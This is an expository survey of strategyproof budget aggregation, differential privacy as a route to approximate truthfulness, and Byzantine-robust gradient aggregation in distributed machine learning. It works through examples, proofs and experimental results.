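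Freeman and colleagues show that no moving-phantom rule is always both proportional and efficient. A proportional rule needs its phantoms to be evenly spaced at some moment, and with three or more members this puts at least two of them strictly between 0 and the whole budget. Whenever two phantoms are in this range and there are enough projects, some reports lead to a division that the members could all improve on. The welfare-maximizing rule is the only one in the class that never has two phantoms in this range at once, so it is the only one that is always efficient. Brandt and others have since proved that no rule of any kind is strategyproof, efficient and proportional under these preferences, as Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) report in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*.

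### What proportionality costs

Cembrano and colleagues measure this loss by comparing the highest possible welfare with the welfare under a proportional rule. They define welfare as the share of the budget spent as each member wishes, added up over all members. Suppose 10 of 100 members want the whole budget for one project, and each of the other 90 wants it for a project of their own. A proportional rule gives the shared project 10 percent and every other project 1 percent, so welfare is 10 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Giving everything to the shared project raises welfare to 10, about 5.3 times as much.

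This is the worst case for 100 members. With n members, the highest possible welfare is at most n/(2√n − 1) times what a good proportional rule achieves, and no proportional rule can guarantee a smaller factor when n is a square number. A limit based on the number of projects, m, instead of members gives a factor of (√m + 1)/2, or 1.5 for four projects. In the 100-member case, the division with the highest welfare leaves 90 members with nothing, which proportionality is meant to prevent.

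A strategyproof rule can reach both limits. Cembrano and colleagues' *UtilProp* raises the phantoms one at a time, like the welfare-maximizing rule, but stops each at its evenly spaced position. On every set of reports, it produces at least as much welfare as any other proportional moving-phantom rule. With the six projects, it gives 30 pounds each to A, B and C. With two supporters of A and one of B, it still gives A ⅔ of the budget and B ⅓. A designer who wants proportionality and cares about total welfare therefore has good reason to prefer *UtilProp* to Independent Markets.

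Proportionality in this sense only constrains the result when every member wants a single project. A stronger version gives each member an equal part of the budget to direct, and requires that no member's part go to a project that receives more in total than that member wanted. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can meet this requirement if it treats all projects alike. Suppose two members divide 24 pounds and want (12, 12, 0) and (8, 8, 8). A rule that does both must choose (8, 8, 8), which spends 16 pounds as the first member wishes. If the first member instead claims to want (10, 7, 7), the rule must choose (10, 7, 7), which spends 17 pounds as that member truly wishes.

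### Rules outside the class

With two projects, moving-phantom rules are the only strategyproof rules that are continuous and treat all members and all projects alike. Freeman and colleagues could not find other such rules for three or more projects and left open whether any exist. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) constructed some in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*.

De Berg and colleagues start from a moving-phantom rule in which all but one of the phantoms rise together and the last stays at 0. If this gives some project more than a fixed limit, say 60 percent, the clerk cuts the project back to the limit and shares the excess equally among the others. The rule is strategyproof, but few councils would want it, because if every member asks for (80, 10, 10), the result is (60, 20, 20). They also found a rule outside the moving-phantom class that respects unanimous wishes, but only for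 two members and three projects.

De Berg and colleagues prove that such rules cannot guarantee a division closer to the mean of honest reports than the limits already known for moving phantoms allow. Many people regard this mean as the fair division because it lets each member direct an equal part of the budget. With m projects, every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats members and projects alike will, for some reports, miss the mean by a city-block distance of at least (m − 1)/m. For three projects this is ⅔, so a third of the budget goes to different projects than under the mean. The moving-phantom rule Ladder never does worse than this with three projects. For two projects the limit is ½, so a quarter of the budget is misplaced, which is also the worst case for evenly spaced phantoms on a line.

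### Whole units

In *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025) study budgets that come in indivisible units, such as posts or hours in a workshop program. One way to divide such a budget is to compute fractional shares and round them with one of the methods that parliaments use to turn vote shares into seats. They show that rounding the result of Independent Markets in several standard ways gives members a reason to misreport. Members have no such reason under the welfare-maximizing rule when its result is rounded with at least one of these methods, Hamilton's, which rounds every share down and gives the leftover units to the shares with the largest remainders.

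A more general solution moves the phantoms in whole units, one project at a time, until the medians add up to the total. Every such rule is strategyproof when members also report whole units. If two members want a single post to go to different departments, the order of the projects has to break the tie. Some of these rules are proportional up to rounding when each member wants only one project.

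Stronger guarantees are harder to reach when the budget must be divided into whole units. With three units and three members, one might require that each member see at least one unit go to a project they want something for. More generally, one might require that no large enough group with a project in common be left out entirely. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues used a computer search to prove that no strategyproof rule that treats members alike always meets this general requirement. The proof uses a case with three members, four projects and three units, and a human-readable version applies strategyproofness 203 times.

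The form of the reports matters even more. If members may report fractions but the result must be in whole units, every strategyproof rule that can produce all possible divisions is a dictatorship, except when there is a single unit and only two projects. A clerk who wants honest reports should therefore ask for whole units. The clerk can also round fractional reports to the nearest whole units and then apply a rule with stepping phantoms. Members can still gain by misreporting under this method, but with m projects a misreport brings the result at most m units closer to what they want, which matters little when the budget has thousands of units.

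### A laboratory test with three projects

Puppe and Rollmann compared the mean with the rescaled median in an experiment in Karlsruhe in October 2015 with 120 participants, mostly students. Participants divided a budget among three projects in groups of five, with half the groups using the mean and half the rescaled median. Each group voted on three different sets of peaks. For each set, they voted for five rounds in which participants knew only their own peak, and then for three rounds in which they knew everyone's. For each of the four sets of peaks in the experiment, one of which was the five-member example above, the most natural equilibrium had the same result under both rules.

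| | Mean | Rescaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes equal to the voter's own peak | 6% | 19% |
| Group results that honest votes would have produced | 0% | 14% |
| Efficient results, only own peak known | 73% | 69% |
| Efficient results, all peaks known | 65% | 89% |
| Average payoff, only own peak known | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Average payoff, all peaks known | 34.2 | 43.4 |

Few participants were sincere under the rescaled median, even though sincerity was part of the natural equilibrium for 18 of the 20 positions a participant could occupy. Sincerity also became less common over the rounds. Participants still earned significantly more than under the mean, whether or not they knew the others' peaks.

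Most of the insincere votes did little damage. About 60 percent of all votes under the rescaled median were best responses to honest votes by the others, and most members had many equally good votes to choose from. Members whose reports did matter seem to have noticed, since 42 percent of their votes were sincere when they knew all the peaks, compared with 19 percent for everyone else. Under the mean, by contrast, every misreport moves the result.

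The rescaled median can be manipulated, but this made no difference in practice. With two of the sets of peaks, one member could have gotten exactly what they wanted by misreporting, as in the five-member example, but nobody in that position found the right report. People with more at stake, or with a computer program to search for the best report, might well find it.

The size of the welfare gain depends partly on the experiment's design. Payoffs fell steeply as soon as the result moved away from a participant's peak, which favors a rule that often matches someone's peak exactly. The rescaled median still did better when welfare was measured simply by distance from the peaks, but the difference was barely statistically significant. In two of the four sets, one member held the median position on every project, so the rule needed no rescaling when votes were honest. The experiment did not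 include a moving-phantom rule, so it cannot show whether full strategyproofness would have made people more sincere.

### A vote with real money

In July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann followed their laboratory work with an experiment on campus. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) reports that they invited 510 people, in 30 groups of 17, to vote by email. Each group divided a 100-euro donation between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half of the groups used the mean and half used the median. With only two projects, the medians did not need rescaling to add up to the total.

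They expected more people to vote under the mean, because every vote counts toward it, whereas most votes leave the median unchanged. Turnout was 29 percent under the mean (74 people) and 26 percent under the median (66 people), a difference that chance could easily explain. Voters also did not judge their influence very differently under the two rules. Taking part actually moved the group's result more under the median (7.9 euros on average) than under the mean (4.5 euros), because a vote that does shift the median can shift it a long way.

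The votes looked much the same under both rules. Strategic voting would have pushed votes under the mean to the extremes, but they were no more spread out than those under the median. When asked, only five voters under the mean and six under the median said they had not voted for the division they really wanted.

In the laboratory, by contrast, sincere votes under the mean fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2 percent in the fifth. The campus voters voted only once, so they could not learn from earlier results, and they earned nothing from the outcome. A council that divides small sums among causes its members like may therefore get honest reports under the mean. That assumption is much less safe when the same people vote repeatedly and their own budgets depend on the result.

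## Very large groups: small influence, differential privacy and approximate truthfulness

One voter could move the mean by at most 1/17 of the budget in the campus groups of 17, and by at most a millionth in a group of a million. A natural defense of the mean is therefore that in a large enough group, nobody can gain enough from lying to bother doing it.

If reports lie between 0 and 1, one sender can move the mean by at most 1/n. No rule that returns the shared value when all reports agree can guarantee a smaller limit. Suppose all n senders report 0 and then switch to 1 one at a time. The result goes from 0 to 1 in n steps, so at least one step must change it by 1/n or more.

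Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, show that under anonymous rules the gain from misreporting becomes negligible in large groups exactly when each sender's influence shrinks to zero. Their result allows preferences with several peaks, as long as a small change in the result makes only a small difference to a sender. With at least five senders, the mean is the only anonymous rule respecting unanimity that makes this gain negligible with the smallest possible group.

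The median fails this test. If 500 senders write 0 and 500 write 1, one more sender can choose any result from 0 to 1. A sender with single-peaked preferences still gains nothing by misreporting, but a sender with two peaks may, like the council member who wanted a whole bridge or nothing.

### Differential privacy

The 1/n bound on a sender's influence doesn't rule out a large gain from misreporting, because a small change in the mean can still matter a great deal to the sender. Suppose a project goes ahead only if the mean of 1,000 reports reaches 0.5, and one sender cares only about whether it does. If that sender can raise the mean from 0.4995 to 0.5005 by writing 1 instead of 0, that shift of 0.001 decides whether the project goes ahead.

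Adding random noise to a rule can limit how much one report affects the probabilities of its results. A rule is *ε-differentially private* if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any set of results by more than e^ε. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced this condition for databases, so that anyone who sees a result learns little about any single person's record. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so when ε = 0.1, changing one report can raise a probability by at most about a tenth of its original value.

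McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that the same condition limits the reward for lying. Let P(s) be the probability of result s when a sender is honest, Q(s) its probability when the sender lies, and u(s) the sender's utility, which must not be negative. Then

Σ Q(s)·u(s) ≤ Σ e^ε·P(s)·u(s) = e^ε · Σ P(s)·u(s).

A lie therefore multiplies expected utility by at most e^ε. If k senders lie together, the limit is e^(kε), because we can change their reports one at a time and each change multiplies expected utility by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.01, one liar can raise an expected utility of 0.5 to at most about 0.505, and a coalition of 50 can raise it to at most about 0.82.

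To make the mean private, the clerk can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale b = 1/(nε), whose density at distance x from the center is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). One report moves the center by at most 1/n, so it changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^((1/n)/b) = e^ε. With 1,000 senders and ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.01, which is also the average size of the noise. The sender who cares about the threshold can then raise the project's chances only from 47.6 to 52.4 percent, instead of from 0 to 100.

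The derivation requires only that u is never negative, so it covers discontinuous utilities. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) defines differential privacy by requiring this bound for every non-negative utility function. The bound also covers side payments within a coalition, because the members' combined utility is itself a non-negative function of the result.

Pai and Roth point out another advantage of differential privacy. Combining the results of two ε-private rules gives a 2ε-private rule, whereas two strategyproof rules may not be strategyproof in combination. In the earlier example of separate medians for a school and a library, a member who wanted the two grants to keep pace could gain by misreporting.

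Larger groups need less noise. If the clerk sets ε = 1/√n, the noise scale is also 1/√n, so with a million senders both are 0.001. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) use the term *asymptotic truthfulness* when the possible gain from lying approaches zero as the group grows.

### A thousand small lies

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 senders have a peak of 0.1 and the other 400 have a peak of 0.5. Honest reports average 0.26. In equilibrium under the mean rule, the 600 report 0 and the 400 report 1, so the result is 0.4.

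| Who exaggerates | Result | Distance from 0.1 | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Only the 600 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Only the 400 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Everybody | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

No sender can move the result by more than 0.001. If one of the 400 reported honestly instead, the result would fall by 0.0005, and if one of the 600 did so, it would rise by 0.0001. Honesty is therefore nearly optimal for everyone, as approximate truthfulness requires, but the result is still 0.14 away from the honest average. Approximate truthfulness limits what one sender can gain by lying, but it doesn't limit the total effect of a thousand small lies.

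Adding senders would not help, because a million senders in the same proportions would also reach 0.4. Renault and Trannoy report that large groups approach the same equilibrium whether or not the senders know one another's peaks.

Adding noise does not help either if each sender's loss is the squared distance between the result and their peak. Let m be the mean of the reports, p a sender's peak and Z symmetric noise with an average of zero. The expected loss is

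E(m + Z − p)² = (m − p)² + Var(Z).

The noise adds the same amount to the loss whatever the sender reports, so it doesn't change the best report. The clerk can make the mean as private as they like, and the equilibrium reports will still average 0.4.

In this example, the median would not give a designer the average peak of 0.26. The median peak is 0.1, slightly further from the average than the equilibrium under the mean rule is.

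### Penalties for lying

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) make a related objection in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Under a differentially private rule, every report is nearly optimal, not just the honest one. A lie can even be the best report whatever the others do.

In their example, a software seller must charge everyone either 0.5 or 1. Each buyer values the software at, say, either 0.7 or 1.2. The seller uses McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism*, which chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. Here, a price's score is the revenue it would bring if the buyers' reports were true. Each low claim makes the low price slightly more likely, so every buyer does best to claim 0.7. If all of them value the software at 1.2 but claim 0.7, the seller almost certainly charges 0.5 and earns half of what was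 possible.

The seller can make honesty strictly better by occasionally using a second mechanism. With a small probability q, the seller ignores the reports and picks one of the two prices by coin toss. Buyers who claimed a value above the price must then buy, and the others cannot. A buyer who values the software at 1.2 but claimed 0.7 misses a gain of 0.2 if the price is 1, so the expected loss from lying is 0.1q. Under the private rule, a buyer gains less than 2ε by lying, so honesty is strictly better once 0.1q is at least 2ε. With ε = 0.001, a 2 percent chance of using the second mechanism is enough.

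Such a rare penalty deters lying only because differential privacy has already made the gain from lying tiny. If one honest report could raise the price for everyone, a buyer might save nearly the full price by lying, and a 2 percent risk of a penalty would not deter them.

Nissim and colleagues apply the same method to choosing sites along a road. Suppose a town wants two clinics and has eleven evenly spaced sites to choose from. On rare occasions, the town puts the clinics at two neighboring sites picked at random and sends each resident to the one nearer their reported address. Residents then do strictly best by reporting honestly, but the guarantee of accuracy is weak unless the population is very large. By the paper's formula, the residents' average journey exceeds the shortest possible average by at most 22 percent of the road's length with a million residents, and at most 2.5 percent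 with 100 million.

This repair requires the designer to be able to impose a consequence on each sender that depends on that sender's own report. A grant is the same for everyone, so a council cannot punish a false report this way. The clerk could sometimes adopt the report of one randomly chosen sender, who would then regret having exaggerated. But each sender is chosen with probability 1/n, so the expected penalty shrinks as fast as the gain from exaggerating. If the clerk did this one time in ten in the example with 1,000 senders, all of them would still do best to write 0 or 1 under squared loss.

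Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, suggest checking a small number of reports instead. This suits facts such as income, age or address, but there is no record to check for how large a grant someone really wants.

### A private median

Some senders also care about what the result reveals about them. A resident who wants a hospital nearby may not want the neighbors to guess that they are ill. Under a private rule, the resident gains almost nothing by being honest, so even a slight worry about exposure could lead them to lie.

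Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, design a median for these senders. The clerk counts the reports at each of a fixed list of locations and adds a random number of extra reports to each, where the probability of adding k is proportional to e^(−εk/2). The result is the median of all the reports, including the extra ones, and the clerk keeps the counts secret. The extra reports act as random phantoms, so for any given draw the rule is a generalized median.

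Chen and colleagues assume that a sender loses little privacy from a result if any other report by that sender would have produced it with nearly the same probability. If a sender lies and the result stays the same, the sender's privacy is unchanged too. If the lie changes the result, the new location is further from the sender's peak by at least the gap between two neighboring locations. This gap is fixed, while the possible loss of privacy shrinks with ε, so honesty is best once ε is small enough. The argument holds even for a sender who is very unlikely to affect the result, because the expected effect on privacy is then just as small.

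The noise does little harm in a large group. With locations at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and ε = 0.5, the clerk adds about 3.5 reports per location, or 39 in all. The 600 senders at 0.1 outnumber the other 400 by so much that the result is practically always 0.1.

### When no individual has any influence

Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studies the limiting case of a large group, a continuum of senders who each have exactly zero weight. No single sender can change the result of an anonymous rule, so every anonymous rule is individually strategyproof, even a perverse one that spends less on a public good when everyone wants more of it. No individually strategyproof rule for a finite group could behave that way, so a continuum model that considers only individual incentives is misleading about even the largest real groups.

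Hellwig therefore requires group-strategyproofness. In finite groups with single-peaked preferences, individual strategyproofness already implies it, but in a continuum no single sender can change the result, so only the group condition restricts the rule. Averaging the peaks violates this condition. In the example, the 400 senders who want 0.5 can all write 1 and raise the result from 0.26 to 0.46.

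The rules that pass work like a series of votes. For each level on the scale, the clerk asks who wants to go higher, and the result is the lowest level at which the share saying yes does not exceed a threshold. The threshold must not fall as the level rises. If it is one half at every level, the result is the median. If it equals the level, so that going above 0.3 requires more than 30 percent to say yes, the result in the example is 0.4, as with evenly spaced phantoms. Hellwig shows that these rules are the large-population version of Moulin's generalized medians, with as many phantoms as real senders.

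These votes can reveal almost the entire distribution of peaks, which would let the clerk work out the average. Hellwig stresses that the average is ruled out because groups would change their votes if the clerk used the information this way, not because the clerk lacks information.

Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, defend a test of individual incentives for a different kind of problem. A mechanism passes if honesty is best in the limit of a very large market, whatever the probability distribution of the other participants' reports, provided that these reports are independent and every type of report is possible. Ordinary strategyproofness also requires honesty to be best in the rare cases where one report is decisive. The large-group guarantee for the geometric median also relies on independent reports.

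Their test distinguishes two ways of selling government bonds. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same market-clearing price. A bidder who cannot move that price should bid honestly, because a lower bid only risks missing a good purchase. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid, so even a bidder who cannot influence the market has reason to bid low. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions but negligible underbidding in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders.

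In 2013, the Wharton School adopted a course-allocation system that passes the test. It told students that each was only one of 1,600 and could not influence course prices, so they should report their true preferences. This is good advice because a student who misreports may get worse courses at the same prices.

The same advice would do little to persuade people whose reports are averaged. Azevedo and Budish prove that an anonymous mechanism passes their test if no participant ever prefers what another receives. When everyone shares a single result, nobody can envy anyone else, so any anonymous rule that the theorem covers passes. A student who lies about courses risks a personal loss, but a sender who exaggerates under the mean gets almost the same result as by reporting truthfully.

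### When small gains do not matter

Leung and Lui suggest that people may ignore small gains because working out which lie would help them takes effort and because lying can be unpleasant. The first reason is weak for the mean, since a sender who expects the result to be too low only has to write the highest number allowed. The second may be stronger. In Puppe and Rollmann's campus vote, most people voted for the division they really wanted, although participants in the laboratory soon learned to exaggerate.

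If senders dislike lying, the mean rule can get honest reports from a large enough group. Suppose each sender would rather accept a result 0.0002 further from their peak than lie. With 10,000 senders in the same proportions as before, exaggerating would bring the result only 0.00005 closer to the peak of a sender in the 0.5 group, and only 0.00001 closer for a sender in the 0.1 group. Everyone therefore reports honestly, and the result is 0.26.

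With 1,000 senders, the same dislike of lying stops only some of them from exaggerating. Those who want 0.5 gain 0.0005 each by writing 1, so they lie. Those who want 0.1 would gain only 0.0001 by writing 0, so they stay honest. The result is 0.46, even further from the honest average than when everybody exaggerates. A designer who relies on this dislike needs it to outweigh the gain from lying for every sender, including those with the most room to exaggerate.

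Larger groups often decide larger sums. If each taxpayer directs 100 pounds of their own tax, one report moves 100 pounds whether there are a thousand taxpayers or a million. Similarly, the influence of the French firms that gave their whole training tax to one school did not depend on how many other firms took part.

Coordination is a greater threat than individual calculation. If a newsletter persuaded all 400 senders who want 0.5 to write 1, and the others stayed honest, the result would be 0.04 from the 400's peak instead of 0.24. Differential privacy cannot usefully prevent this, because keeping the coalition's factor e^(400ε) below 1.5 requires an ε of about 0.001, and the noise then has a scale of 1, as wide as the whole range of reports. Adding more senders does not help if the coalition remains 40 percent of the group, because ε must shrink in proportion to 1/n and the noise stays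 just as wide. Under a generalized median, the 400 cannot all gain by misreporting together.

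## Distributed machine learning with faulty or hostile workers

When computers train a machine-learning model together, a server has to combine their reports into one result, which is a version of the council's problem. But the main worry here is faulty or malicious reports, so engineers ask how much harm a few of them can do.

A model is a long list of numbers, its *parameters*, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. In *distributed training*, many computers, called *workers*, share this job. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to all n workers. Each worker uses its own examples to compute a *gradient*, a vector that gives, for every parameter, how fast the error rises as that parameter increases. The server combines the gradients with a rule F and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

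new parameters = old parameters − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ),

where γ sets the size of the step. Usually F is the mean. In *federated learning*, the workers may be hospitals or banks that keep their data private and send only updates, as Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. The server then cannot check a gradient against the data behind it.

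### One worker can control the mean

A *Byzantine* worker is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists attackers, software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of such failures.

An earlier version of the work, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), proves that a single Byzantine worker can make the mean equal any vector U. If the other gradients add up to S, the worker sends n·U − S, and the server's average is U. This is the best response under the mean, r = n·p − S, applied to every parameter at once. Unequal weights do not prevent this, because a worker with any nonzero weight can scale its message to compensate. By repeating this every round, the worker can prevent training from converging.

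### Rules that replace the mean

Suppose a model has one parameter and seven workers. Five honest workers send 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13, which average 10, and two Byzantine workers send 120 and 670. The mean of all seven is 120.

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the obvious repair, which is to adopt the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That total is smallest at the mean. In the example, one Byzantine worker reports 670 to drag the mean far away, the other reports exactly the new mean, 120, and the server adopts it.

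*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose instead, ignores distant reports when it scores each candidate. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If up to f workers may be Byzantine, the server does the following:

1. For each report, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other reports.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them, which gives the report's score.
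3. It adopts the report with the lowest score.

In the example, f is 2, so Krum scores each report on its three nearest neighbors. The report of 11 has neighbors 12, 13 and 8, so its score is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, the lowest of the seven. The report of 120 scores about 35,000. Krum can still select a Byzantine report, but only if it is close to honest ones, because there are too few other Byzantine reports to fill its list of neighbors. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2.

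*Multi-Krum* averages several of the reports with the lowest scores. In the example, averaging the five lowest-scoring reports gives 10, the honest average. Engineers have long preferred this version, but no one proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

The other common replacements are the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, which appeared in earlier sections. The two medians are the same when there is only one parameter, and both give 12 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In the example, it averages 11, 12 and 13, which also gives 12.

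*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) compares the computation and prior knowledge these rules require. Krum uses the distance between every pair of workers, so its computation grows with the square of the number of workers, while either median's grows roughly in proportion to that number. Krum also requires the server to know f, but neither median does. The trimmed mean needs a value for f too, and Wang, Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* that the share of Byzantine workers is usually unknown in practice.

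### Error rates when all workers draw on the same data

The classic accuracy results come from Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They assume that all honest workers draw their examples from the same source. Let each of the n workers hold k examples, and let δ = f/n be the Byzantine share. Leaving out constants and the effect of the number of parameters, the error of the trained model is

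δ/√k + 1/√(nk) for the trimmed mean, and δ/√k + 1/√(nk) + 1/k for the coordinate-wise median.

The term 1/√(nk) is ordinary sampling error. It would remain even if every worker were honest and the server could pool all nk examples.

The term δ/√k is the error added by the Byzantine workers. An honest worker's gradient, computed from k examples, typically differs from the true gradient by an amount proportional to 1/√k, so a Byzantine worker can report a gradient that is wrong by about that much without looking unusual. If a share δ of the workers all err in the same direction, they shift the result by about δ/√k.

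The 1/k term arises because the median of skewed data differs from the mean. Averaging over more examples makes each worker's gradient less skewed, so this term shrinks quickly. It is no larger than the sampling error once each worker has at least as many examples as there are workers.

With n = 100 workers, k = 10,000 examples each and a Byzantine share of δ = 10 percent, the Byzantine term and the sampling error are both 0.001, and the median's extra term is 0.0001. Quadrupling the number of workers halves the sampling error but leaves the Byzantine term unchanged. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve an error of lower order than δ/√k + 1/√(nk).

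Later work mostly refined how the error depends on the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduced this dependence and proved a matching limit for *strongly convex* problems, whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl. Wang, Zhang and Li reached nearly the same rates as Yin and colleagues when only a few of very many parameters matter.

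The Byzantine term also explains why screening out absurd values isn't enough. Several workers can coordinate moderate errors that pass every rule described so far, because each error lies within the normal scatter of honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) notes that a small bias that is hard to detect in any one round can accumulate over many rounds until training fails. One defense is to have the server look at each worker's history, since a consistent bias doesn't cancel over time as random errors tend to.

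### Honest workers with different data

The problem is harder when honest workers hold different kinds of data. For example, a hospital that treats mostly children will send unusual gradients, and a rule that filters out unusual reports may discard information that the other hospitals cannot supply.

This can happen without any Byzantine workers. Karimireddy and colleagues imagine an odd number of workers, about half of whom send 1 while the rest send −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return whichever value more workers sent. To test the effect, they trained models to recognize handwritten digits with 20 honest workers, using a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. The table gives the percentage of test images that the models classified correctly.

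| Rule | Workers hold similar data | Workers hold different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 |

When workers held different data, models trained with the robust rules learned the common digits but learned little about the rest. Having each worker use more examples per round would not fix this, because the differences in their data would still make their gradients differ.

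When workers hold different data, attackers can also pass as honest. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, 5 of 25 workers copied one honest worker, which gave that worker's data too much influence. No filter can tell the copies from the original. Accuracy fell to 37 percent under Krum and 64 percent under the coordinate-wise median, but stayed at 93 percent under the mean.

*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (Wu and Shi, 2026) shows that no rule can solve this problem completely. Suppose three workers report −a, 0 and a, and the server knows that exactly one is Byzantine. The honest average is −a/2 if the third worker is Byzantine and a/2 if the first is. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule must miss the honest average by at least a/2 in one of them. More computing power or more examples per worker would not help,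 because any rule can miss by this much even when honest workers make no errors.

### The error that remains

To compare rules under these conditions, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule's error against the spread of the honest gradients. Let x̄ be the average of the n − f honest gradients and V their average squared distance from x̄. A rule has *robustness coefficient* κ if, whatever the other f workers send,

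‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ·V.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose f workers send 1 and the rest send 0. If the workers sending 1 are Byzantine, the honest gradients are identical and V is 0, so the rule must return 0. But the workers sending 1 may be honest, with f Byzantine workers among those sending 0. The honest average is then f/(n − f) and V is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule receives the same gradients and still returns 0, so its squared error is f²/(n − f)², which is f/(n − 2f) times V.

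The next table gives proven upper limits on κ. The limits for Krum and Multi-Krum follow from the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues, and the rest follow from those of Allouah and colleagues. Multi-Krum here averages n − f reports.

| Rule | 1 percent Byzantine | 10 percent Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 2.6 |
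| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Lowest possible κ | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The limit for the trimmed mean approaches zero as the share of Byzantine workers does, because the rule then averages nearly all the reports. For Krum and the medians, by contrast, κ is at least 0.9 even if no worker is Byzantine, because when 11 of 21 honest workers report 1 and the other 10 report −1, these rules return 1 although the average is about 0.05.

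The aggregation error carries over to the finished model. Let ζ² be an upper limit on V throughout training, so that ζ measures how diverse the honest workers' data are. The honest workers' average gradient is zero at the model that is best for them. Allouah and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of gradient descent, the squared length of this average gradient is at most about 4κζ².

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, split the remaining error into two parts. The *optimization error* shrinks as training continues, but the *Byzantine error* doesn't. Writing κ as ρδ, where ρ describes the quality of the rule, they prove that for some problems the Byzantine error is at least of the order

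√(ρδ)·ζ.

Their proof resembles the example with −a, 0 and a. They construct two training problems that have different best models but for which a rule with the required robustness returns the same combined gradients. Any training method then ends at the same model in both cases, and that model must be wrong in at least one.

For the best rules, ρ hardly changes while δ is small, so quadrupling the Byzantine share roughly doubles the floor. Doubling ζ also doubles it. If all honest workers have the same data, ζ is 0 and the floor disappears. Shi and colleagues also present a training method that reaches the floor, up to a constant factor, on non-convex problems, including neural networks. The number of gradients it needs matches their lower limit up to logarithmic factors. Further improvement therefore requires fewer Byzantine workers, less diverse gradients or stronger assumptions about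 what Byzantine workers can do.

### Mixing gradients before combining them

The server can reduce the diversity of the gradients before applying a robust rule, since diversity causes so much of the trouble. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with *bucketing*, in which the server shuffles the gradients, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Suppose there are a large number of workers, half reporting 1 and half reporting −1. If the server pairs them at random, about half the pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is 0, which is also the mean of all the reports.

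Averaging inputs in groups of size s reduces the variance of the honest inputs by a factor of s, but one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole group. If 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, they can spoil up to 4 of 10 pairs, raising their share from 20 to 40 percent. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that pairing can therefore cut a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

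Allouah and colleagues introduced *nearest neighbor mixing*, which is deterministic. The server replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with seven workers, the five reports nearest to any honest report are the five honest ones, so each honest report becomes 10. The reports of 120 and 670 become 32.8 and 165.2. Mixing therefore moves the median from 12 to 10, which is the honest average.

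Mixing also helps when the honest workers disagree. With 11 workers at 1, 10 at −1 and f = 2, mixing changes each 1 to 3/19 and each −1 to −1/19. The median falls from 1 to about 0.16, much closer to the true average of 0.05.

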